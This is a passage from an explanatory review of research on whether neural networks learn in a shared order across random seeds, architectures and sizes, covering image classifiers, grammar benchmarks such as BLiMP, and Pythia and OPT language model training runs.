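A small number of dimensions doesn't by itself imply a shared learning order. A network that took the shortest route from equal probabilities for all labels to certainty about the correct ones would improve on every image at the same rate. That route also fits largely within the first few dimensions of the map, but the real networks all took a different one.

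Comparing the paths themselves gives better evidence. Mao and colleagues took the shortest route from equal probabilities to the correct labels and defined a network's progress as the position of the nearest point on it, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. They then compared networks at equal progress, which removes differences in speed. The paths fell into two main clusters, one for convolutional networks and one for fully connected networks and vision transformers. A fully connected network links every unit to every unit in the next layer, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines them with attention heads. Within each cluster, models at equal progress were on average about 0.1 apart, compared with ½ ln 10, or about 1.15, between equal probabilities and the correct labels. Architecture influenced the path most, followed by the optimisation method, while different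 starting weights led to very similar paths. Even networks that had first learned random labels, and so began far from the usual starting point, soon joined the other paths when they trained on the correct labels.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks share a path because they fit the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. To check this, they rebuilt the map from only four points: equal probabilities, the correct labels, and the average predictions of networks early and late in training. This map preserved the distances about as well as the first few dimensions of the original. The early and late averages capture what the networks have in common at those stages, so the result is consistent with the explanation. It doesn't show which images are responsible.

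The shared starting point may be another reason for the small number of dimensions. Ten dimensions still captured 87% of the structure with artificial data, even when the data had no strong directions of variation, if the networks started by predicting nearly equal probabilities. Mao and colleagues attribute the small number of dimensions to both the starting point and the structure of typical datasets. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes it mainly to the task, arguing from linear networks, whose training is simple enough to analyse mathematically.

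The study covers a wide range of designs, but its evidence is weaker for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. The transformers had a median test error of 32.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.6% for the large convolutional network, so they were poor examples of well-trained transformers. The researchers also excluded configurations that failed for numerical reasons from an initial 3,120, which left fewer transformers than most other designs. On test images, the paths of different architectures were further apart than on training images, and three dimensions captured only 63% of the structure.

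### What the early images have in common

Repeated training on the same dataset can show that the learning order persists across seeds, but it can't show by itself which property of an image causes it to be learned early or late. Pliushch and colleagues tried to find such a property by measuring simple image statistics, including entropy (how varied the pixel intensities are), the number of visually uniform segments, total edge strength, and the share of frequency components needed to reconstruct the image.

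On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday scenes that often contain several objects, the networks first agreed on images with low entropy and few segments. These images also tended to have fewer and larger objects, and people had needed less time to find the objects in them. The pattern reversed on ImageNet and on a set of photographs of materials, where the networks first agreed on images with higher entropy and more segments, so simple images do not always come first. The trend was small on ImageNet and marginal on CIFAR-10.

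Even on Pascal VOC, the reported correlation of 0.88 for entropy shows that average entropy rises with agreement, but not how well entropy predicts which image a network will learn next. It compares the level of agreement at each epoch with the average entropy of the images agreed on at that epoch. Two quantities that both rise steadily during training will correlate strongly even if one of them rises only slightly.

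Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, looked instead at how an image relates to the rest of its dataset. Their consistency score is the probability that a network classifies an image correctly after training only on other images, averaged over training sets of different sizes. They estimated this by training 2,000 networks at each size, from 10% to 90% of the data. Typical images, such as centred close-ups, had high scores. Images with wrong labels, ambiguous contents or unusual subjects (a burning forest, for example) had low scores, and the networks did worse than chance on some of these even with 90% of the data.

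The consistency score correlated strongly with how quickly networks learned the same images when those images were in the training set. A network could in principle memorise an odd image as fast as a typical one, so this correlation wasn't guaranteed. It suggests that the images learned early are those whose labels the network can infer from the rest of the data. Two simpler scores based on distances between raw images had almost no correlation with consistency on CIFAR-10 (−0.06 and −0.01), so pixel distance doesn't capture the relevant similarity. But the consistency score itself comes from neural networks, and it doesn't explain why they pick up these regularities and not others.

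Baldock and colleagues found a link between prediction depth and learning time, which is compatible with this account. But the link holds within each network, so two architectures could both have it and still rank the images differently.

Some of the shared order among images is an order among categories. In the small-mammal experiment, Hacohen and colleagues found that at first only images from two of the five categories reached full agreement, and the other categories followed later. Category frequency can't explain this, because each category had the same number of images. The networks initially used only some of the labels, so some images may have counted as learned early just because the networks were giving their label to many other images too.

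### Different training data and unfamiliar images

A shared order could also come from quirks of the images in a training set. To test this, Hacohen and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, into 60 parts of 1,000 and trained a separate collection of networks on each part. Although the collections shared no training images, they learned the same test images in nearly the same order. The order therefore depends more on the kind of data than on the specific examples. All 60 parts came from the same source, though, so the experiment doesn't show that networks trained on differently collected pictures of clothing would learn in the same order.

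Hacohen and colleagues report finding no real dataset on which networks didn't share a learning order, but they mostly used standard benchmarks, with fixed categories and a label for every example. Networks agree less on final answers when images differ from the training data. The 27 ResNet-50s agreed most on ImageNet's own test images and less on images that resembled them less, such as artificially generated pictures and random noise, though always more than chance.

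Jordan found a similar effect on accuracy in 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. The estimated standard deviation of their underlying accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on new images of the same kind and 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, on sketches of the same categories. The choice of seed can therefore matter on other images even when it makes almost no difference on the benchmark, and the order in which networks learn to classify those images may also vary more.

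## The order in which language models acquire grammar

Unlike an image classifier, which researchers test on the task it was trained to do, a language model trains only to predict the next word. It gets no labels for which sentences are grammatical, so any grammar it learns is a by-product. To find out when it learns a rule, researchers need a test that works at every checkpoint, including early ones when the model can't yet answer questions.

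### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell". The second is wrong because talking requires an animate subject. A model's log-probability for a sentence is the sum of its log-probabilities for the words, each given the words before it. The model passes if this sum is higher for the correct sentence. The model needs no extra training for this test, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

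The benchmark *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 challenges, each a set of 1,000 minimal pairs. They cover 12 areas of English grammar, including subject-verb agreement and "islands" (parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of). The pairs come from templates filled with words from a vocabulary (*MultiBLiMP 1.0*, 2025), so many sentences are odd, but the pooled judgements of human raters match the answer key about 96% of the time.

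### Similar scores across seeds, sizes and training texts

Choshen and colleagues trained four copies of a tiny GPT-2 with four layers, one small GPT-2 with twelve, and TransformerXL, a related design with a memory for earlier text. The main training text was English Wikipedia plus a collection of books, about 3 billion words. At each checkpoint, they correlated the models' performance vectors, the lists of 67 accuracies described earlier.

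The correlation between the four seeds was 0 before training and extremely high after 10,000 steps. The models still had a lot to learn at that point, and the correlation remained high as their perplexity fell from 10.9 to 6.7 at 70,000 steps. The tiny and small GPT-2s had correlations above 0.9 when compared at equal perplexity. The evidence for TransformerXL is weaker because the researchers judged the similarity of its learning curves by eye. Its vocabulary differs from GPT-2's, so the two models' perplexities can't be compared.

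The two sizes of GPT-2 also tended to get the same individual pairs right, with an average kappa of 0.83. Only two challenges had values as low as 0.5 to 0.6. The average is much higher than the roughly 0.5 that van der Wal and colleagues found between seeds on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the sentences in a minimal pair often differ by a single word, so models that all give the same word a higher probability will give the same answer.

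Training text mattered more than the seed. Choshen and colleagues trained three more tiny GPT-2s, on web pages, film subtitles and news. These models resembled each other less than the four models trained with different seeds did, although the gap shrank during training.

To test whether progress is one-dimensional, the researchers compared the tiny GPT-2 throughout its training with fixed checkpoints of the small one. The correlation with each checkpoint rose until the two models had about the same average score, peaked above 0.9, and fell once the tiny model had overtaken the checkpoint. We would expect this if both models follow the same path. Finished models from other groups showed a similar but weaker pattern, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Surprisingly, the tiny GPT-2 was more like an LSTM, an older kind of network, than a large GPT-2, even after training on the same kind of text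 as the large model.

A model's average score predicts its strengths and weaknesses well if the reference model is closely related to it, and only roughly otherwise. A correlation of 0.9 explains 81% of the variation between challenges, while a correlation of 0.6 explains 36%.

Two 5-gram models served as a comparison, one trained on the same Wikipedia and book text as the tiny GPT-2 and the other on newswire. Their correlation with the tiny GPT-2 was not high when average accuracy was equal, and it didn't peak there either. The same text and the same average score are therefore not enough to produce the same profile. However, a 5-gram model can't solve challenges that depend on words further back than the previous four, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this limit from the effects of other differences between counting word sequences and training a network.

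### Word frequency first, word order later

Some BLiMP challenges require no grammar. Choshen and colleagues tested a unigram model, which uses only how common each word is. It scored 100% on seven challenges, 98.1% on another and 0% on eight more. In one challenge, the correct sentence always has a pronoun like "she" where the wrong one has "herself", so choosing the more common word always works.

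Early in training, the tiny GPT-2 behaved partly like this unigram model. It did well on six of the eight challenges that word frequency solves, and scored 0% on three of those that word frequency gets wrong. Suppose two models both score 100% on those six challenges and 0% on those three, while their scores on the other 58 are unrelated, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Their performance vectors would still have a correlation of about 0.61. A correlation of 0.6 with an unrelated model could therefore come from extreme scores on only a few challenges, but the values above 0.9 must reflect much broader agreement.

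The researchers also built two bag-of-words versions of the tiny GPT-2, which ignored word order. One used all the preceding words and the other used only the last five. At first, the ordinary model's scores were closer to those of these versions than to those of n-gram models, which do use word order. Later, its scores were closer to those of the n-gram models, and the five-word version became a worse match than the unlimited one. The network seems to have relied first on which words had appeared, and then increasingly on their order and on words further back.

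### Learning times in 48 runs

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of a twelve-layer GPT-2 on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text. This gives 1,128 pairs of models to compare, whereas four seeds give only six. They ran 96 tests, mostly from BLiMP, every 100 training steps. By the end of training, all 48 models scored above chance on 64 of the tests.

Unlike Choshen and colleagues, they assigned each test a learning time, the point at which the model reached 90% of its final accuracy on that test. They ranked the 64 tests by learning time in each model. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743, higher than in any of 1,000 comparisons with shuffled ranks. By the formula for averages in the previous section, the mean rankings of two groups of 24 such models would have a correlation of about 0.99. The typical order is therefore very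 stable, although individual runs depart from it noticeably.

The relative threshold makes some of these learning times doubtful, because a model can reach it by guessing on any test where its final accuracy is below about 55.6%. If the same tests end that low in every run, they will tend to count as learned early in every run, which raises the correlation even if the runs don't share a learning order. Evanson and colleagues suspect a problem of this kind because their ranking oddly places subject-verb agreement in simple sentences among the last skills learned and a long-distance question construction among the first.

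The order mainly reflected how quickly the models improved on each construction, rather than when they started improving. When the researchers divided the tests into early, middle and late groups, performance on 95% of the tests in all three was already improving within the first 300 steps. The models were making progress on complex constructions before they had mastered the simple ones.

Models also sometimes passed a test without knowing the rule. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model gets the verb right even if it matches "is" to the nearest noun, "lady", instead of the subject. Replacing "lady" with "ladies" removes this shortcut. When a clause separated the subject from its verb and the nearest noun differed in number from the subject, the models never did better than chance. They passed the test as a whole because of sentences in which the shortcut worked. On three tests with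 counterparts in a study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children, 46 of the 48 models followed the children's order.

### When scores fall or never settle

A learning time makes most sense if accuracy rises and then stays high. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, tracked accuracy on every BLiMP challenge through one epoch of training in ten models. Four were small models they trained themselves, which had 3 to 11 million weights and saw 10 or 100 million tokens. The other six were Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Accuracy got worse or never settled in 27% of the curves from the small models and 22% of those from Pythia. Averaging over whole areas of grammar hid much of this.

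On some pairs of related challenges, performance improved on one as it deteriorated on the other. A single change in a model's preference can cause this. Evanson and colleagues' models initially favoured plural verbs, so their accuracy rose on sentences that needed a plural verb and fell on those that needed a singular one. In such cases, the apparent order of learning depends on which form the test counts as correct.

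The two BLiMP studies disagree about the challenge that contrasts ordinary pronouns with words like "herself". Choshen and colleagues list it among those on which their model started well and then got worse, while Bunzeck and Zarrieß found that accuracy was almost always stable and perfect. Bunzeck and Zarrieß didn't calculate how far their models agreed on the order of learning, so their study doesn't show a failure to replicate the shared order. They did find that the curves for a given area of grammar were similar across models, which fits with a shared order. But a ranking of all 67 challenges includes many that models don't learn at any single moment.

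### How much depends on frequency

Models may learn a construction late because it is rare, complex or both. Evanson and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, changed the frequency directly. They trained a small GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine BLiMP challenges on which it did worst, all below chance. For each challenge, they trained another model after replacing 1% of the text with synthetic documents containing about 3,000 sentences of the relevant kind.

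Accuracy improved on eight of the nine challenges. On one about where words like "ever" can appear, it rose from 20.9% to 69.4%. On another about reflexive pronouns, about 30 examples raised it from 37.2% to 72.3%. Llama-3 70B, which is more than 500 times as large, scored 49.6% on the same challenge after training on more than 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Adding the same amount of synthetic text without the targeted construction brought no comparable gains.

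These constructions were difficult in large part because examples were scarce. Accuracy on another test involving reflexive pronouns fell from 49.0% to 46.0%, so adding that many examples doesn't remove every difficulty. Renduchintala and Bhatia compared final accuracies, not learning times, but their results suggest that a modest change to the training text could also move a construction to a different place in the order.

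### Grammar before facts and meaning

The order in which models learn broad kinds of knowledge is easier to establish than the order in which they learn 67 challenges. *Probing Across Time* (Zeyu Liu, Yizhong Wang and colleagues, 2021) followed RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, during training. Probing means training a separate small classifier on a network's internal activity to find out whether it contains, for instance, a word's part of speech. Probing can detect information that the network doesn't yet use in its predictions, so it may date learning earlier than a test of behaviour would.

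According to Bunzeck and Zarrieß's summary, RoBERTa's BLiMP scores levelled off after about 20% of training. The model learned word forms and short-distance syntax first and island constraints later, while its scores on common sense and reasoning kept fluctuating. They also cite a 2023 study in which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that BERT, a similar model, acquired syntax after about 10% of the first epoch and general knowledge of the world later.

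Newer models show a similar division. *CxMP* (2026) tested OLMo-2, an openly published language model, on BLiMP and on the meanings that sentence patterns add to their words. BLiMP accuracy reached about 80% by 50 billion tokens and then gained only one or two points, while understanding of the patterns improved until the end of training. A ceiling in BLiMP may explain part of the contrast, since even Llama-3 70B scores only 84%.

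*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion weights both started to favour correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", by about 100 million tokens of training. The vectors that represent words began to settle only well after 1 billion tokens. The researchers interpret this as the models learning form before meaning, but a word's vector can keep changing long after the model uses the word correctly. The study also relied on a small set of hand-made tests.

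### Small corpora and other languages

The direct evidence for a shared order across seeds comes from English and from GPT-2 models with at most about 124 million weights. Later studies of other languages and small corpora mostly compare scores or timing, so they don't show whether the full order is shared.

Several studies belong to or build on BabyLM, a competition to train models on at most 10 or 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a child hears. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review this work in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and conclude that models do much of their learning within 10 million words. With 100 million, they tend to be good at the same things and still fail at many of the same others. The kind of text had no consistent effect. In one comparison, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words had the same overall BLiMP score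 whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, though they could still have learned grammar in different orders.

*BLiMP-RO* (2026) reports that models have persistent difficulty in Romanian with binding (which noun a pronoun can refer to) and with moving words out of clauses. English models also struggle with these areas, so the difficulties may share a cause. The Romanian result concerns only finished models, however. *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026) followed models that learned another language before English, with text written as speech sounds. Models with different first languages continued to score differently on simple English grammar tests throughout their English training, so earlier training can affect progress for a long time.

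How the text is divided also matters. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compared models that read pieces of words, as GPT-2 does, with models that read single characters. In the subword models, success at recognising words was closely correlated with success in more than half of BLiMP's areas of grammar, while the correlation was much weaker in the character models. Word recognition and grammar may therefore be closely linked in GPT-2 partly because the model is given ready-made pieces of words.

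## Word predictions across seeds, architectures and training data

A grammar test records only a language model's choice between two prepared sentences. The probabilities that a model gives to words in ordinary text are a much broader record of its behaviour, and researchers can compare them word by word between runs. These comparisons show that language models pass through the same stages of prediction whatever their seed or architecture, although two finished training runs of the same model often give different answers to the same question.

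### From common words to longer contexts

The stages are visible in the text models produce. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five copies of a GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 5.1 billion tokens of web text, each with different starting weights and a different shuffle of the data. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first", and by step 10,000 they mostly wrote coherent sentences. Their predictions were closest to word frequencies at about step 1,000, and then to 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram probabilities in turn.

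GPT-2 is a transformer, a design built around attention heads. To find out whether other designs go through the same stages, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 new models with 130 to 169 million weights, six seeds each of a transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads. Runs with the same seed trained on the same text at the same steps, whatever their architecture. Each run lasted 4,000 steps and covered about 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers also used eight published GPT-2s and the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion weights and were trained on a different collection, the Pile. They analysed 1,418 models in total, counting each checkpoint separately.

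They tested the models on 77,999 sentences that appear in neither training collection. In each sentence they picked one word, the fifth or later, and recorded the log probability each model gave it. They correlated these values with n-gram probabilities from each model's own training text. In every kind of model, the correlation peaked first for word frequency and then for n-grams of increasing length. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in the larger models.

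The researchers also fitted a regression that predicted each model's log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability, and how similar the word's meaning was to the average meaning of the words before it. The weight on frequency rose to a peak, then fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose sharply, and finally both levelled off. At the frequency peak, the three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. They explained less afterwards, but still at least half, even in the largest models.

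All the models went through these phases in the same order, though their timing varied. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, whereas the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes entered them later. Models trained on OpenWebText generally reached the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step contained only a quarter as many tokens.

### How much of the agreement comes from word frequency

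From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the 18 new models correlated at 0.93 or higher, both between seeds and between architectures. The seed determined the order of the data as well as the starting weights, so two transformers with different seeds saw different text at each step, and shared data order can't explain their agreement.

Word frequency is a much better explanation, at least early in training. Suppose the three measures explain a share *R*² of the variance in each of two models, in the same way, and that whatever they leave unexplained has a correlation of *c* between the models. The overall correlation is then

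*r* = *R*² + (1 − *R*²)*c*.

If *R*² is 0.98, *r* is at least 0.98 even when *c* is 0. A correlation of 0.93 at that stage shows little more than that both models have learned which words are common. If *R*² later falls to 0.7, however, a correlation of 0.93 requires *c* to be about 0.77, so the models must also agree on much that the three measures miss. Any two good models of English would share some of this agreement. For instance, a name that appeared ten words earlier is likely to come up again, and a 5-gram model can't use this.

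Chang and colleagues measured the surprisal of a million tokens in context at 222 checkpoints and dated the learning of each token by the halfway rule described earlier. On a logarithmic scale, these learning times had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. Word frequency alone explained 76% of the variance in a token's average learning time over the five runs, and adding five other properties of the text raised this only to 78%.

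Frequency explains less of the variance in any single run, about 67%, because averaging removes some of the random variation between runs. If frequency were all that the runs had in common, their learning times would have a correlation of about 0.67. The observed correlation is 0.84, which implies that the variation not explained by frequency has a correlation of about 0.5 between runs. Frequency therefore accounts for most but not all of the shared order of tokens.

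The remainder may arise partly because the halfway rule tends to give early learning times to tokens the model never learned. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens with some of the lowest 5-gram probabilities and earliest learning times. For 96% of them, surprisal never improved on random guessing by more than 5%. If the rule misdates the same tokens in every run, it raises the correlation without any shared learning.

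A typical token's learning curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens, although with a million tokens that still leaves about 700 closer ones. The surprisal of some tokens suddenly rises or falls partway through training, often at similar points in all five runs. Each run shuffled its data differently, so a particular batch of text can't have caused these shared changes. Chang and colleagues take them as evidence that models can learn some things only after others, but the runs also shared a training schedule, which could produce some changes at the same step.

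### Why runs grow apart as they improve

Because correlation ignores the overall level and spread of the scores, it can be close to 1 even if one model is far more confident than the other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full set of next-token probabilities. For models that assign probabilities *p* and *q* to each token *w*, it is

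KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ_w *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)).

The KL divergence is 0 if the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text and over pairs of runs, using five seeds for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Until about step 16, the runs were fairly similar because they all gave every token nearly the same probability. They then became much more similar until step 256, as they learned word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply, as they began to use context. After that, at about the time induction heads form, the larger models slowly converged again. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Chang and colleagues' five GPT-2s showed a milder version of the same pattern. The correlation between their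 predictions was highest at the word-frequency stage and lowest near the 5-gram stage, then rose until the end of training.

The loss fell throughout, so the runs were getting better at prediction even while they diverged. An invented example shows how this can happen. After "she poured a glass of red", the next word is "wine" 90% of the time and "light" 10% of the time. After "the car stopped at the red", the percentages are reversed. Two runs begin by learning that the words are equally common overall, so each run gives each word a 50% chance in both contexts. Each has a loss of 1 bit, and the divergence between them is 0. Next, run A learns the first context and run B learns the second. Each run's loss falls to 0.73 bits, but the average divergence between them rises to 0.63 bits. Once each run has learned the other context too, its loss falls to 0.47 bits and the divergence returns to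 0.

Both runs went through the same stages, learning word frequency first and context second, but they learned the two contexts in opposite orders. Real runs differ much less, since Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between learning times. Still, even a partial difference in order would make the runs' predictions diverge for a while.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs came to agree closely on frequent tokens and on function words, such as "the" and "of", but ended up further apart on infrequent tokens than they were before training. The runs also diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words. The researchers caution that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected when and how sharply the runs converged and diverged.

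Runs of larger models also agree more closely on how much attention each token receives. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured this in ten runs of each Pythia size, after removing the effect of the token's position. The agreement between one run and the average of the other nine was 0.78 for the smallest models, 0.95 for those with 160 million weights and 0.94 for those with 410 million.

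### Shared stages and different answers

PolyPythias, released by van der Wal and colleagues, contains ten runs at each of these five sizes. Accuracy on benchmark questions began to improve at about step 1,000 at every size. At about the same point, the models' internal activity began to carry more information about parts of speech, sentence structure and other linguistic properties, and most of this improvement was over by step 10,000.

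Agreement on individual answers, however, peaked near step 1,000, when Cohen's kappa between seeds was about 0.7. By step 10,000, kappa had settled at about 0.5, the level mentioned earlier. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.7 means that two runs give the same answer to 77.5% of the questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means 62.5%.

The early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge, because the models' answers were only beginning to improve on guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs started with the same incorrect default answers. This would fit the word-frequency stage, since runs that prefer the option with the most common words would choose the same one regardless of the question.

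The researchers also compared each run's answers with its own final answers. At step 10,000 this kappa was about 0.5 too, so a run agreed with its final answers about as much as it agreed with another seed at the same step. Afterwards, each run moved closer to its final answers but the seeds didn't move closer to each other, because the runs were settling on partly different answers.

This moderate agreement is compatible with very high correlations between log-probabilities, because a multiple-choice answer depends only on differences between the options. Suppose 90% of the variance in log-probability is between questions (for example, because some have longer answers, which score lower), 5% comes from differences between options that all runs share, and 5% is random variation between runs. The correlation between two runs is then 0.95. But the variation between questions shifts every option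 in a question equally, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen, and half of the remaining variance is random. If each question has two options, the differences are normally distributed and neither option is favoured overall, two runs would choose the same answer only two-thirds of the time, for a kappa of 0.33.

Averages are much more stable, because random differences between answers largely cancel out over many questions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. For scores well above chance, the median gap between the best and worst seed was equivalent to about one percentage point of accuracy, but a tenth of the gaps were equivalent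 to eight points or more. The phases that Michaelov and colleagues found are also based on averages over tens of thousands of words, so they can look nearly identical in runs that disagree about many individual words.

### Starting weights or data order

To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, van der Wal and colleagues released six variants of the Pythia model with 160 million weights. Three were meant to differ from the original only in their starting weights, and three only in their data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study how much different kinds of text contributed at each stage of training. The broad stages were the same in all the variants, but data order seemed to matter somewhat more than starting weights.

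That comparison now looks unreliable. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the released files and found that the three models with supposedly different starting weights actually share the original's starting weights and data order. They are near-repeats of one run, so they can't show how much the starting weights matter. Even so, their final weights were about as far from the original's as those of the models with different data orders. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that tiny differences early in training can grow large. The main PolyPythias runs that the paper checked (seeds 1 to 3) do have different starting weights.

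### Two failed runs

Two of the 50 PolyPythias runs went wrong despite sharing a recipe with the other seeds. Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, 410 million weights, had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identified the same two runs from their predictions, which were far from the other seeds' predictions at the end of training.

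van der Wal and colleagues also looked for stages in the weights themselves. For each checkpoint they calculated 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights and how much they varied. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a run moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics, and infers the state at every checkpoint. They called the resulting sequence of states a training map.

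With five states, every stable run passed through them in the same order without going back. In the models with 160 million weights, the four transitions came at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with little variation between seeds. The timing was much less regular in the models with 410 million weights, even among the stable runs. The two failed runs entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later returned to an earlier state. They departed from the usual sequence long before their benchmark scores dropped.

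These states describe the models' weights, so a shared sequence of states doesn't show that the models learned skills in the same order. Any statistic that rises steadily in every run would produce such a sequence. All the runs of a given size also followed the same learning-rate schedule, and the researchers note that how fast the models' internal representations changed roughly tracked that schedule.

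### What the small models predict

van der Wal and colleagues argue that trends in small models predict those in larger ones. They probed the models' internal activity for seven kinds of linguistic information and compared the results across sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for the probes' scores, 0.98 for how efficiently the models encoded the information, and 0.94 for how much its encoding changed between checkpoints.

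These correlations are weak evidence of a shared learning order. Each one combines all seven tasks and all checkpoints, so it will be high if some tasks are easier than others at every size and scores rise during training. The smaller models would also have been misleading about benchmark accuracy. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models.

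The researchers also used the small models' training maps to predict the final accuracy of the ten largest runs, which trained models with 410 million weights. They fitted the states on models of one small size, assigned those states to the large runs' checkpoints, and predicted each run's accuracy from how often it visited each state. States from the models with 31, 70 and 160 million weights explained at least 96% of the variance in accuracy, while those from the smallest models explained only 18%.

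The high figures could partly reflect the small number of runs. The five counts always add up to the number of checkpoints, so only four can vary freely, and with ten runs, four irrelevant predictors would explain about 44% of the variance on average. Much of the remaining variance came from the two failed runs, so the method mainly identified failures. A reliable prediction also required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which was too late to save much computation.

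## Models of different sizes compared at equal loss

Researchers can compare two seeds of one model step by step, because both learn at about the same pace. Larger models usually learn more per step, so researchers comparing models of different sizes must choose how to measure progress. They can match models by steps, tokens, computation or loss, and these choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

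### Four ways to line up two runs

Meta's OPT language models show how far these measures diverge. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, report that every OPT model trained on 300 billion tokens, but in batches of different sizes. The smallest model, with 125 million weights, took 600,000 steps of half a million tokens, while the one with 13 billion weights took 75,000 steps of 4 million. By step 10,000, the smallest had seen 5 billion tokens and the 13-billion-weight model 40 billion. Computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the largest model, with 175 billion weights, used about 1,400 times as much as the smallest for the same amount of text.

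In this invented example, the large model has eight times as many weights as the small one. Each cell gives accuracy on plurals, translation and capital cities, in that order.

| Tokens seen | Small: loss | Small: accuracy | Large: loss | Large: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.0 | 20%, 0%, 10% | 3.6 | 60%, 10%, 10% |
| 2 billion | 3.8 | 40%, 0%, 20% | 3.4 | 80%, 30%, 20% |
| 4 billion | 3.6 | 60%, 10%, 30% | 3.2 | 90%, 50%, 30% |
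| 8 billion | 3.4 | 80%, 30%, 40% | 3.0 | 95%, 70%, 40% |

At equal tokens, the large model is ahead on plurals and translation. It is behind at equal computation, because training the small model on 8 billion tokens takes as much computation as training the large one on 1 billion. At equal loss, the two models match exactly on both skills. But comparing them at equal loss hides their agreement on capitals. Accuracy on capitals depends only on how much text a model has read, so the two models score the same at equal tokens. At a loss of 3.6, however, the small model scores 30% and the large one 10%.

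A single run learns things in the same order whether we measure its progress by steps, tokens, computation or loss, because the first three rise together while the loss falls, apart from small wobbles. If a skill counts as learned at 30%, the small model learns plurals, capitals, then translation, and the large one learns plurals, translation, then capitals. These orders differ however we line up the runs. The choice of measure does affect claims about timing, and it affects studies that compare what models can do at matched points in training, as most comparisons across sizes do.

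When models are compared at equal steps or equal computation, differences in tuning also affect the result. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with many randomly chosen settings, such as different learning rates. Only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for models with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A small model that lags at a given step may therefore just have a bad learning rate.

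### What the OPT models learn at the same perplexity

All the OPT models share a tokenizer and training text, so their losses are comparable. Xia and colleagues examined between 18 and 36 checkpoints from each of six models, with 125 million to 175 billion weights. For each of 102,350 tokens of held-out book text, they fitted a straight line to the token's perplexity from a given checkpoint to the end of training. They classed a token as falling if the slope was significantly negative, rising if it was significantly positive, and stagnated if the slope was not significant and the first and last perplexities were within 5% of the token's average. About 40% of the tokens met none of these criteria.

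When the loss on a token had stopped falling in the model with 1.3 billion weights after 10% of its training, it generally stopped falling in the larger models too. But tokens that had stagnated in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. We'd expect this pattern if models of all sizes learn tokens in the same order. Loss can also stagnate on tokens that a model will never predict well, but these were mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and similar tokens, so the models had probably learned them. Their frequency alone could explain why they were learned early.

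After 10% of training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse at predicting some tokens. Larger models also got worse at predicting these tokens at first, but then improved. The researchers looked at the tokens' parts of speech and positions in the text but couldn't work out what they had in common.

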